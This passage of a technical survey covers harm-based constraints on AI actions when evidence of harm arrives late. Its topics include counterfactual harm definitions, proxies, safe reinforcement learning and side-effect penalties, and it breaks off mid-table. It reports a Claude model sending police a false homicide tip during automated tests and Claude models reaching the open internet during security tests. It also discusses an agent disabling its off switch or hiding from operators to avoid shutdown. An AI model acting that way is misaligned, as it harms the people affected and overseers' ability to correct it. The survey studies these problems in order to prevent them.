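# Harm Constraints and Delayed Measurement: Checking an AI System's Actions for Harm That Has Not Yet Appeared

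## What a harm constraint needs to know, and when

A harm-based constraint is a rule that permits an AI system to take an action only if the harm it causes, or is forecast to cause, stays at or below a set limit. A hospital could let software recommend drug doses if it injures no more than one patient in ten thousand. A company could let an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as filling in web forms) work on any site as long as nobody ends up worse off. Like the medical maxim "first, do no harm", these rules are difficult to apply because somebody has to apply them before any harm has appeared.

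The pre-action check is the test that a proposed action has to pass, and it can use only what is available at that moment. Evidence of harm may come weeks or years later. Measurement latency is the time between an action and the first usable evidence of whether it did harm. Until that evidence comes, the check has to use an estimate of harm or a substitute quantity, and the estimate reintroduces the uncertainty that the constraint was supposed to exclude.

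### Constraints and penalties

A designer who wants a system to avoid harm can use a penalty or a constraint. A penalty subtracts λ units of benefit for each unit of harm, and the system picks the action with the highest score. A constraint rules out every action whose harm exceeds a fixed level c, and the system picks the most beneficial action among the rest. Unlike a constraint, a penalty allows any amount of harm if the benefit is large enough.

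A penalty on harm sometimes gives the same result as a limit on it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that this holds when the problem is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl) and the designer already knows the right penalty coefficient. Deep learning problems are seldom convex, and the designer seldom knows the coefficient. In the paper's counterexample, a system picks a number x between 0 and π/2 and must minimize cos x while keeping sin x, the harm, at or below a limit of, say, 0.5. The best permissible choice is x = π/6, where harm is exactly at the limit. If a penalty on sin x replaces the limit, no coefficient leads the system to π/6. Any coefficient below 1 sends it to π/2, where harm is 1, twice the limit, and any coefficient above 1 sends it to 0, where there is no harm but the objective is at its worst.

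Even where a workable coefficient exists, someone has to find it by trial and error, because its value has no meaning on its own. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, finding the coefficient that made a network shed half its parameters took seven training runs. They also point out that lowering a coefficient relaxes a requirement as surely as raising a limit does, but passes for routine tuning rather than a visible change to the rules. This accountability problem matters more for harm than for network size.

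Penalties are still useful inside a constrained system. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), on AI advice for clinical decisions, requires the risk of harm across the patient population to stay at or below a level δ. To find candidate policies, the method penalizes actions on a list of harmful ones, in proportion to the estimated probability that the patient has a severe condition. It then audits the candidates against δ itself. But an audit needs cases whose true answers are already known, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint satisfied on past data need not hold on new data.

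### The ideal rule and the rule that can run

Write s for the situation, a for the proposed action and h(s,a) for the harm that the action does in that situation. The ideal rule is:

$$\text{take action } a \text{ only if } h(s,a) \le c.$$

No system can run this rule, because h(s,a) is not available when the decision falls due. What a system can run is:

$$\text{take action } a \text{ only if } \hat h_t(s,a) \le c,$$

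where $\hat h_t$ is the estimate made at time t from the information available at t. The two rules disagree in two kinds of case. If the estimate lies below the limit and the harm above it, the check lets a harmful action through. If the estimate lies above and the harm below, the check refuses a harmless one. A designer can move the threshold to get fewer errors of one kind, at the cost of more of the other. Only a better estimate reduces both.

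Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts harms into four categories: those that have occurred, probable ones (a deployed system has a known weakness, and identifiable people are exposed to it), implied ones (evidence from comparable systems makes harm plausible) and speculative ones (nobody is exposed yet). When an action is checked in advance, any harm it might cause falls into one of the last three categories, because it has not yet occurred. Records of earlier harms may be available, but how far they apply to the next action must also be estimated.

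### Harm compared with what?

The rule needs a definition of h. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either treatment, but doctors prefer treatment 1, apparently because it kills no one who would have lived without treatment.

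Their definition captures this by comparing each person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a stated default action ā. If the action a led to outcome y, the harm is

$$h(a,s,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,s,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,s,y^*)-U(a,s,y)\}.$$

Here U measures how well off the person is, and y* runs over the outcomes that the default might have produced. For each y*, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been, or zero if they would not have been better off, and weights it by the probability of y* given what happened. Averaging over the possible outcomes y gives the expected harm before the action, which is the h(s,a) that a constraint needs. With "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because one patient in ten dies who would have recovered untreated. Without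 the zero in the formula, the patients whom treatment 2 saves would cancel out those it kills.

Whether an action counts as harm depends heavily on the default, and Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition. If Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs, she has not harmed him, because the natural default is that she keeps them. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so withholding them harms him.

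A harm constraint also depends on which causal paths it counts. Suppose Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. Bob is no worse off than if Alice had done nothing, so the total harm is zero, and a constraint on total harm would permit the robbery. Richens and colleagues therefore also define harm along particular paths. Direct harm counts only the path straight from the action to the outcome, and indirect harm counts the path through something in between, here Eve's decision. To find the direct harm, we keep Eve's behaviour as it actually was (she did not rob Bob) and ask how Bob would have fared had Alice left him alone. He would have kept what Alice took, so the direct harm is his full loss.

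After defining harm, Richens and colleagues build a system that maximises U − λh, which is utility minus harm weighted by λ, the system's aversion to harm. For aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, setting λ to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A prescriber cannot tell from the value of λ how much harm remains at the lower dose, which is the figure a constraint would start from.

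In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead count an action as harmful if it caused an outcome below a default level of well-being and some alternative would have led to a better one. They calculate that the two treatments harm 16% and 20% of patients under this definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with provable safety properties, starts from a definition of this type. The choice of definition affects which treatments are allowed even before questions of measurement arise, since with a limit of 5%, the definition of Richens and colleagues permits treatment 1, while that of Beckers and colleagues rules out both treatments.

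### Can any specification capture harm?

Philosophers have not settled what harm is. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) quotes one who calls the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble". Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, goes further: Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification is impossible wherever harm has its definition outside the system's own specifications. A shorter statement of the argument, by Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, runs as follows. Let O be the truth about harm and H(O) its entropy, the amount of uncertainty there is to resolve. Let I be the specification, and I(O;I) the mutual information, the part of that uncertainty which the specification resolves. Then, whenever H(O) is above zero,

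$$I(O;I) < H(O),$$

whatever the algorithm and however much data it has. Young derives this from the data processing inequality, a theorem by which processing a signal can never add information about its source, together with the fact that O is external.

The theorem yields "at most", not the strict inequality. The gap between the two sides is H(O|I), the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification is known, so the strict version holds only if some uncertainty remains. For example, if somebody else tosses a fair coin and the specification copies the result, the coin is external to the specification and has one bit of entropy, all of which the specification captures. To exclude this case, "external" has to mean that the specification never fully determines O, and then the premise already contains the conclusion.

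The remaining claim is empirical and plausible. Young points out that medicine has not fully specified harm after millennia of effort. But an incomplete specification can still be safe. Applying a constraint requires only knowing whether each action's harm exceeds c, and a cautious rule can get the dangerous cases right while leaving most of the concept unspecified. A dose ceiling far below the toxic level is an example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) frames the question in this more useful way and derives a lower bound on how much information about the true objective a *safe* stand-in must contain. The bound depends on explicitly stated conditions, including that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent. That assumption is disputable, since we can learn a good deal about one poison from knowing that another is bad.

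Even if everyone agrees on the definition of harm, the default action and the limit, the harm still has to show up in some measurement early enough for the check to use it.

### Four defects of the harm signal

Delay lets a mistake repeat, because the check keeps permitting a kind of action that it would refuse if the evidence were available. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out tasks on randomly selected webpages. By the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model sent the tip on 18 July 2026, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard of it on 7 October. Anthropic shut down the automated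 test that had produced the tip only after discovering it. The harm was slight, because the tip landed in spam and never reached an investigator. In separate incidents, Claude models reached the open internet during security tests. Anthropic dates the earliest of these to April 2026 and the start of its transcript review to 23 July, a gap of at least twelve weeks.

More computing power can improve a forecast made on the day of the action, but it cannot supply evidence that does not exist yet or recover what nobody recorded. *agent-risk* (2026) gives an extreme example of a missing record. A log shows whether an agent's run ended in harm but not the step at which the harm happened, so runs with harm at step 1 look identical to runs with harm at step 3. The operator then adds a stricter gate that aborts runs at step 2, which prevents all of the harm at step 3 and none of the harm at step 1.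 The harm rate after the change could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 1. No analysis of the old log can narrow that range, but logging the step would reduce it to a single number.

**Indirection** can make a check miss harm that an action causes through other people's decisions, or attribute to the action harm that would have happened anyway. CSET describes the Dutch tax authority's fraud-prediction system, which wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. The authority stopped the payments, and households fell into debt. A check limited to the system's immediate output, a risk score, would have missed this harm.

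Computation helps here up to a point. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) tests language models on 100 scenarios in which a harmless-looking request leads to indirect harm, and reports an improvement of over 20% from projecting how a model's advice would spread through society. But nobody ever observes the same person both with and without the action. Trials of the two treatments above would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either one. For both treatments, those figures are compatible with any counterfactual harm from 0 to 20%, and more computation on the same figures would not narrow that range. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper end of such a range when the causal model is unknown. That is safe, but under a 5% limit it rules out treatment 1, which by construction harms no one.

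When harm is rare, a check can look accurate without detecting anything. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a check that approves everything is right 99.99% of the time. A trial of 10,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, and an estimate fitted to such a trial will tend to put the risk near zero. Actual rates can be far lower than 1 in 10,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search behind the internet incidents found four cases in 481 million transcripts. Going over the same records again adds no new harmful cases. Simulation can produce any number of them, but they are harmful only as the simulator defines harm, and they won't include dangers its builders left out.

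**Noise** scatters the estimate around the true value, so the check wrongly passes some actions near the limit and wrongly blocks others. This is a bigger problem when a system searches among many options. Suppose errors in the estimate let an action whose harm is over the limit pass the check 5% of the time. If a system tries 50 such actions with independent errors, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes. Using more computing power to search raises that chance. Averaging reduces noise only when the measurements are independent, and independent measurements of delayed or rare harm are scarce.

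Harm checks also face a limit on what can be computed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 result that, for sufficiently expressive systems, whether an action will cause harm is undecidable at runtime, meaning that no procedure answers the question correctly in every case. This worst-case result matters less in practice than the four defects, because a check can return "unclear" and refuse the action. The problem then becomes what is lost through those refusals.

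### Ten million actions

For example, a system might propose 10 million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its check, which is good by ordinary standards, catches 90% of harmful actions and blocks 1% of harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocks | 900 | 99,990 | 100,890 |
| Check allows | 100 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

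The check stops 900 harms and lets 100 pass. It also refuses 99,990 harmless actions, about 111 for every harm it prevents, so fewer than 1 refusal in 100 is correct. For half of the refusals to be correct, the check would have to block only about 0.009% of harmless actions instead of 1%. Whether 111 needless refusals are acceptable for each prevented harm depends on the harm. Most people would accept them to prevent a fatal overdose but would switch the check off if it prevented only a misdirected email.

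So far the example has no clock in it. Let the system take 1 million actions a day, and let harm show 60 days after the action. Each day brings 100 harmful proposals, of which 10 get through. By the time the first one comes to light there have been about 600. In general, the number that pass before the first correction is

$$\text{actions per day} \times \text{share harmful} \times \text{share missed} \times \text{days of latency}.$$

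With a latency of one day, the figure would be 10. If faster hardware doubled the rate of action, the 600 would become 1,200. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes somebody recognises the first harm on the day it appears, traces it to the system and repairs the check immediately.

The latency also affects what the operator can know about the check. Nobody can confirm the 90% catch rate on live traffic until the harms have had 60 days to appear. The 1% figure is even harder to verify, because the consequences of a blocked action never happen, so wrongful and rightful refusals look the same in the records. To measure the difference, the operator has to let some of the blocked actions go ahead, which the constraint forbids.

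### Proxies

The usual approach is to measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the harm and can be measured in time. A predictive proxy is a forecast of later harm, made by a model or a person. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth distinguishes proxies that cover only some of the features that matter, proxies that cover all of them with the wrong weights, and proxies that measure something different that happens to correlate with them. All three are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines make it their target.

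*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* lists several ways this happens. Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score, which is how the lucky actions passed the noisy check above. An extreme score may occur in circumstances very different from those where the correlation between proxy and goal was observed. When the causal path from proxy to goal is indirect, intervening can break the link between them. Systems that can influence their own proxy add a further difficulty. Medical statisticians have worked out conditions under which a proxy is valid.

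Proxies can still be useful, as Neth's own example shows. Two goods, x and y, compete for limited resources. True value is their sum, but the proxy counts only x. Maximizing x gives a true value of about 4.25, which is a loss for a system that starts with 3 of each good (a true value of 6) but a small gain for one that starts with 2 of each (a true value of 4). The proxy and the pressure on it are the same in both cases, so whether the result is a loss or a gain depends on the starting point.

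## A robot that learns to predict its own safety violations

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. A robot that learns this way will bump into things, so researchers have built predictive proxies that use earlier accidents to estimate the risk of each action. Robotics is a favourable test of these proxies because collisions are much easier to measure than most harms.

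### A budget for the total

The standard way to add a limit on harm is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides a reward $r_t$, each step t has a cost $k_t$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t k_t\Big] \le b.$$

Here b is the budget, E is the average over many runs, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

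The budget limits an average over whole runs, while a pre-action check needs a figure for one action in one situation. Suppose the budget is one collision per 100 runs. A policy that drives perfectly in 99 runs and steers into a wall in the hundredth stays within budget, and the inequality doesn't identify the turn towards the wall as the action to refuse. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that the cost signal becomes sparse as violations become rare, so a policy that is already fairly safe has little to learn from.

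Averages can also hide how often a system exceeds its safety limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, on simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but exceeded the limit more often, at a rate of 15.8% against 12.3% for Safe AD. On the four-legged Ant, A-Lag exceeded the limit about half as often as Safe AD but by about twice as much each time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, argues that safety should not be just another term in the reward, because a single violation may be catastrophic and may be unacceptable even during training.

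### A risk estimate for each action

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, turned the budget into a test of single actions. Their harm signal is binary: $v_t$ is 1 if the robot is violating a constraint at step t, for instance by touching an obstacle, and 0 if it isn't. A violation ends the run. From these signals a neural network called the safety critic learns the risk function

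$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,j}\, v_{t+j} \;\Big|\; s_t,a_t\Big].$$

Since a run contains at most one violation, this would be the probability that the robot ever violates the constraint if the discount were 1. A discount below 1 makes it a discounted probability, in which later violations count for less.

The critic learns from one step at a time, using the relation

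$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = v_t + (1-v_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,E_\pi\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

With a discount of 0.8, a collision has a risk of 1, an action that leads straight to it has 0.8, and the action before that has 0.64. Over many updates, the risk spreads backwards from the collision to the actions that led to it. The method deals with delay by giving early actions a risk estimate even though nobody labelled them as dangerous.

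Two policies share control of the robot. The task policy, which learns only from reward, proposes an action, and the robot carries it out if $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise a recovery policy, which learns only to lower $Q_{\text{risk}}$, picks a different action. $Q_{\text{risk}}$ corresponds to the estimate $\hat h_t$ in the general rule, and ε to the limit c. When the recovery policy steps in, the task policy is trained as if its own proposal had led to the result, so it learns which proposals make no progress. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

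### How late can a violation come and still count?

A violation that is certain to happen n steps from now adds $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,n}$ to the risk. With a discount of 0.9, a certain collision 30 steps away adds 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, so the critic assigns it the same risk as a 4% chance of an immediate collision. Any threshold above that value allows the action. With a threshold of $\varepsilon$, the check allows an action that makes a violation certain if the violation is at least $\ln \varepsilon / \ln \gamma_{\text{risk}}$ steps away.

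Thananjeyan and colleagues used discounts between 0.5 and 0.85. The last column below follows from their settings for one of the two versions of the recovery policy, assuming the critic's estimates are exact.

| Task | Discount | Threshold | Latest certain violation that still blocks the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 steps away |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 steps away |
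| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps away |
| Maze seen through images | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 steps away |
| Lifting a block | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps away |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps away |
| Physical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps away |

Such short horizons can work because a robot can usually turn away from a wall within a few steps. The horizon has to cover the time between the last action that could prevent the harm and the harm itself. For a drug that slowly damages the liver, that could be years. With a threshold of 0.3, the discount factor must be above 0.98 to block an action that is certain to cause harm 60 steps later.

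Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a higher discount made the critic's warnings come earlier, but too high a value spread the predicted risk over so much of the map that safe and unsafe positions became hard to tell apart. This is likely because later actions matter much more than the current one over a long horizon. If every step carries a 2% chance of a violation, the chance of one within 100 steps is 87%, and making the current step perfectly safe lowers it by only about 0.3 percentage points.

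They tuned both the discount and the threshold for the best ratio of successes to violations. That is sensible engineering, but the threshold therefore doesn't represent an amount of harm that anyone had decided to accept.

### What the robots did

The tests covered six simulated tasks and one physical one. In four simulations the robot had to find its way past obstacles or through a maze, and in two it had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. In the physical task, a da Vinci surgical research robot guided by an overhead camera had to bring its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

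The simulation experiments compared Recovery RL with one method that ignored constraints and five that used penalties. One of the five subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward. The other four shared Recovery RL's safety critic, so the comparison mostly measures how a system uses a risk estimate. Three of them put the critic's estimate into the training objective with an adjustable or scheduled coefficient, and the fourth, SQRL, added a filter that rejected risky actions.

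Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the violation totals and summarize them with the ratio (cumulative successes + 1) / (cumulative violations + 1). In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On the physical robot, where it was compared only with the unconstrained method and one of the penalty methods, its ratio was 3 times that of the next best. This is good evidence that separating the two policies helps, but it doesn't show that violations stayed below any particular limit, because 99 successes with 9 violations give the same ratio as 999 successes with 99 violations.

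In the block-lifting task without the moving arm, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of the remaining violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot failed to escape it. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was in control in none of the violations, because the critic missed the danger every time. Thananjeyan and colleagues find the block-lifting result encouraging, since a robot that detects danger could call a human supervisor. But their count includes alarms that came too late, and a supervisor who takes over two steps before a collision may have no safe action left either.

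*Learning When to Act* (2026), a later experiment, compares a veto with a penalty more directly by applying the same one-step-ahead safety test in both ways. The veto allowed no violations, by construction, but this result covers only dangers that the test can detect one step ahead. The penalty, whose coefficient adjusted itself during training, allowed violation rates of up to 35.4% on a simulated quadrotor, and 59.35% by the end of training.

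### Assigning blame when only the whole run has a label

Recovery RL needs to observe each violation when it happens, but in many settings a person can judge only afterwards whether a whole run was acceptable. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. It is hard to set a penalty for time outside the lane that suits every speed and road, but someone can watch the drive and accept or reject it. The learner then has to work out which steps led to a rejection.

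TraCeS does this with a network that estimates the probability that a run is still free of violations after T steps, as a product of one factor per step:

$$\hat P(\text{no violation by step } T) = f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_T, \qquad 0 \le f_t \le 1.$$

A factor of 1 means that a step gets no blame. If five steps have the factors 1, 1, 0.98, 0.3 and 0.95, the run has a 28% chance of being acceptable, which is the product of the factors, and the fourth step gets most of the blame. No factor can exceed 1, so later steps cannot raise that chance after a violation has lowered it. During training, the network adjusts the factors until their products match the labels. Steps that are also common in accepted runs end up with factors near 1, and steps that occur mostly in rejected runs end up with lower ones.

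Each step's cost is then the negative logarithm of its factor (0, 0, 0.02, 1.20 and 0.05 in the example). Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the factors, so ordinary methods for constrained Markov decision processes can use them. If the designer wants at least 90% of runs to be acceptable, the budget is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Low and colleagues prove that this budget is stricter than the 90% requirement, so a robot that stays within the budget also meets the requirement, as long as the network's estimates are accurate.

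The tests used 12 simulated tasks in which a hidden cost limit of 25 determined the labels. TraCeS kept its average cost below 25 on all 12. A simpler learner with the same kind of labels exceeded the limit on 7, and PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method with access to the true costs and the limit, exceeded it on 5. The tradeoff was that TraCeS earned lower reward on most tasks. On HalfCheetah, it earned about 2,370, compared with 3,010 for PPO-Lagrangian.

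In these runs, however, the learner received a label every 5 or 20 steps, which narrows the search considerably. If a run is acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the violation happened between those steps. With a single label at the end, which is closer to delayed harm, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks. On HalfCheetah it was 50.8, about twice the limit. In a small trial with human labels, a person judged whether HalfCheetah fell over within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs, TraCeS kept it upright in 67% of test runs, compared with 50% for RLSF, an earlier method.

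The factors measure association, not cause. Low and colleagues report that blame tends to peak around the step at which the total cost crosses 25, even though every costly step in these tasks adds the same amount to the total. When harm appears long after its cause, the same tendency could put the blame on a symptom. TraCeS also doesn't block unsafe actions. It shapes the policy during training, and Low and colleagues acknowledge that violations still occur while the policy learns.

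### When the readings themselves are late

A robot can also receive sensor readings late or carry out commands late. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys methods for such delays and finds that the two main safety tools handle them differently. A limit on cumulative cost can account for late violations, because they add to the total whenever they occur. But the survey's formula discounts later costs, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 500 steps later counts for less than 1% of an immediate one.

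A safety filter needs the current state because it corrects each action just before the system carries it out. If a car is moving at 20 metres per second and its readings are half a second old, the obstacle ahead is 10 metres closer than the filter's data show. In a survey, Alves Neto lists outdated information in safety filters as an open problem and concludes that current methods work for moderate delays but often degrade when delays are large or highly variable. The survey covers lags in sensors, motors and networks, where the evidence already exists but arrives late.

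### Harm judged one step at a time

Recovery RL counts a collision against an action even if the robot would have collided anyway. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) instead counts a patient as harmed at a given step only if the chosen treatment leads to a worse outcome at that step than a reference treatment would have. The harm rate is the probability of such harm among patients in the same state. The method subtracts a penalty for the harm rate from the outcome and learns a policy from the result. Li, Wu and Shi show that each penalty coefficient gives the same policy as some limit on the harm rate.

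On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, the method lowered the estimated harm rate from 26.8% to between 6.5% and 13%, depending on the settings. The average outcome fell by 6% to 19%. These harm rates depend on an assumed correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, because the records show only one outcome per patient. Li and colleagues varied that correlation from 0 to 1, and the harm rate fell substantially in every case.

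This definition mostly leaves out harm that appears later. Suppose the reference drug gives a patient an outcome of 5 every month. A new drug gives 6 in the first month but damages the kidneys, and from then on the new drug gives 3 a month where the reference drug would give 2. Given the patient's condition at the time, the new drug does better than the reference every month, so the recorded harm is zero, even though the patient's total over a year is 39 instead of the 60 they would have had on the reference drug from the start.

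The loss still lowers the total outcome that the policy maximises, so the policy may well avoid the drug. But it counts there as lost benefit, which gains for other patients can offset, and a limit on the harm rate does not restrict it. To count it as harm, the method would have to compare the whole future under the new drug with that under the reference drug, much as some side-effect penalties simulate what would follow if the system did nothing.

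### Where the examples of harm come from

A risk function needs violations to learn from, so Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately caused some by steering the simulated and physical robots towards the nearest obstacle and by adding random errors to the gripper's movements near the blocks. Across the seven tasks, 7,770 of the 92,000 recorded steps contained a violation, including 649 of 6,000 on the physical robot. In the block-lifting task, Recovery RL did much worse without this initial data, while switching off the critic's later updates reduced its performance far less.

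Performance held up with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. The smaller set would include about 18 violations if the proportion stayed the same. But those violations were toppled blocks in a simulator. If 1 real action in 10,000 does harm, collecting 18 examples would take about 180,000 actions and harm 18 people. Most real settings are also far more varied than a table with a few blocks on it.

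Low and colleagues suggest labelling failures after deployment, which lets the harm happen first, or collecting labels in simulation, which covers only the harms that the simulator contains. A critic that wrongly rates an action as dangerous may also never be corrected, because the action is blocked and its outcome is never observed.

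## Side-effect penalties: effects that appear after the action

A learned risk function needs examples of harm. Between 2018 and 2021, several researchers tried to do without such examples by penalising an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. A robot carrying a box across a room should then go around a vase in its path, even if its designers never thought about vases. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the approach assumes people have already arranged the world roughly to their liking, so large changes tend to be unwelcome.

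Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, give the agent the reward

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and λ is the penalty's weight. They chose a penalty because a constraint seemed too rigid. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid the agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the reward for making the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds isn't enough to justify walking through a vase.

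### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works as long as only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues show how it fails otherwise, using a gridworld, a simulated board where an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The eating can't be undone, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

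A second baseline, inaction from the start, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, which keeps the agent's earlier actions and replaces only the latest one with doing nothing. The penalty counts each effect once, at the step that causes it.

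### Two measures of change

Relative reachability measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of its own reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi E\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and a discount $\gamma_r$ below 1 makes distant states count as less reachable. The measure averages the losses over all states in the set S:

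$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\{0,\;R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s)\}.$$

An older measure checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so the penalty for breaking one vase was the same as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes the two cases, but each additional broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before. Suppose a room contains ten vases and $\gamma_r$ is 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all possible states unreachable, because the vase is intact in half of them, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001.

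Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward that the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in their test. The absolute value matters because an agent that hides from its operators to avoid being shut down gains options, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise that gain.

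Neither measure distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones unless the designer builds that in. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller will choose a reaction that releases a small mass of toxic waste over one that releases a larger mass of oxygen. Raising λ doesn't help, because the controller will shut the plant down before it switches to the safer reaction.

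### A vase that breaks later

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. The agent lets go at step 1, and the vase falls during step 2 and breaks at step 3. The stepwise baseline for step 3 is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. The vase is broken in that state too, so the baseline matches the actual state and the agent receives no penalty for the breakage.

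Relative reachability would register some of this loss at step 1, because an agent that can't catch a falling vase has already lost every state in which the vase is intact. It can still miss the harm when the agent is able to intervene. If the agent puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt, it can lift the vase off again, so almost every state is still reachable. By the time the vase falls off the end, the fall is the default outcome, so it adds no penalty.

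Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at the first step should incur a penalty of 1/(1−γ) before scaling, which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments. The actual penalty is 1, because the calculation assumes that an agent that did nothing now would disable the switch at the next step.

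Inaction rollouts are the usual repair. A world model simulates what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing more. A second simulation starts from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two futures. The vase on the belt breaks in one simulation and survives in the other, so the agent pays as soon as it puts the vase down. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V(s) in the penalty, such as the reachability of a particular state, with a weighted average over the simulated future:

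$$\bar V(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\, V\big(s^{(k)}\big),$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state after k steps of doing nothing. A permanent loss that begins n steps after the action has a weight of $\gamma^n$. With a discount of 0.99, a loss that begins 300 steps later counts for about 5% of an immediate one, so late harm fades here much as it does in a robot's risk function. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which is simpler but can miss whatever happens after it.

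### The open door

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues show that rollouts can fail even when the simulation is perfect. In their example, an agent must open the front door of a house to go to a store. Unless the agent closes the door behind it, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The table gives a penalty of 1 if the vase breaks and ignores other effects and discounting.

| Move | Resulting state | Penalty: stepwise baseline with rollouts | Penalty: inaction from the start |
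|---|---|---|---|
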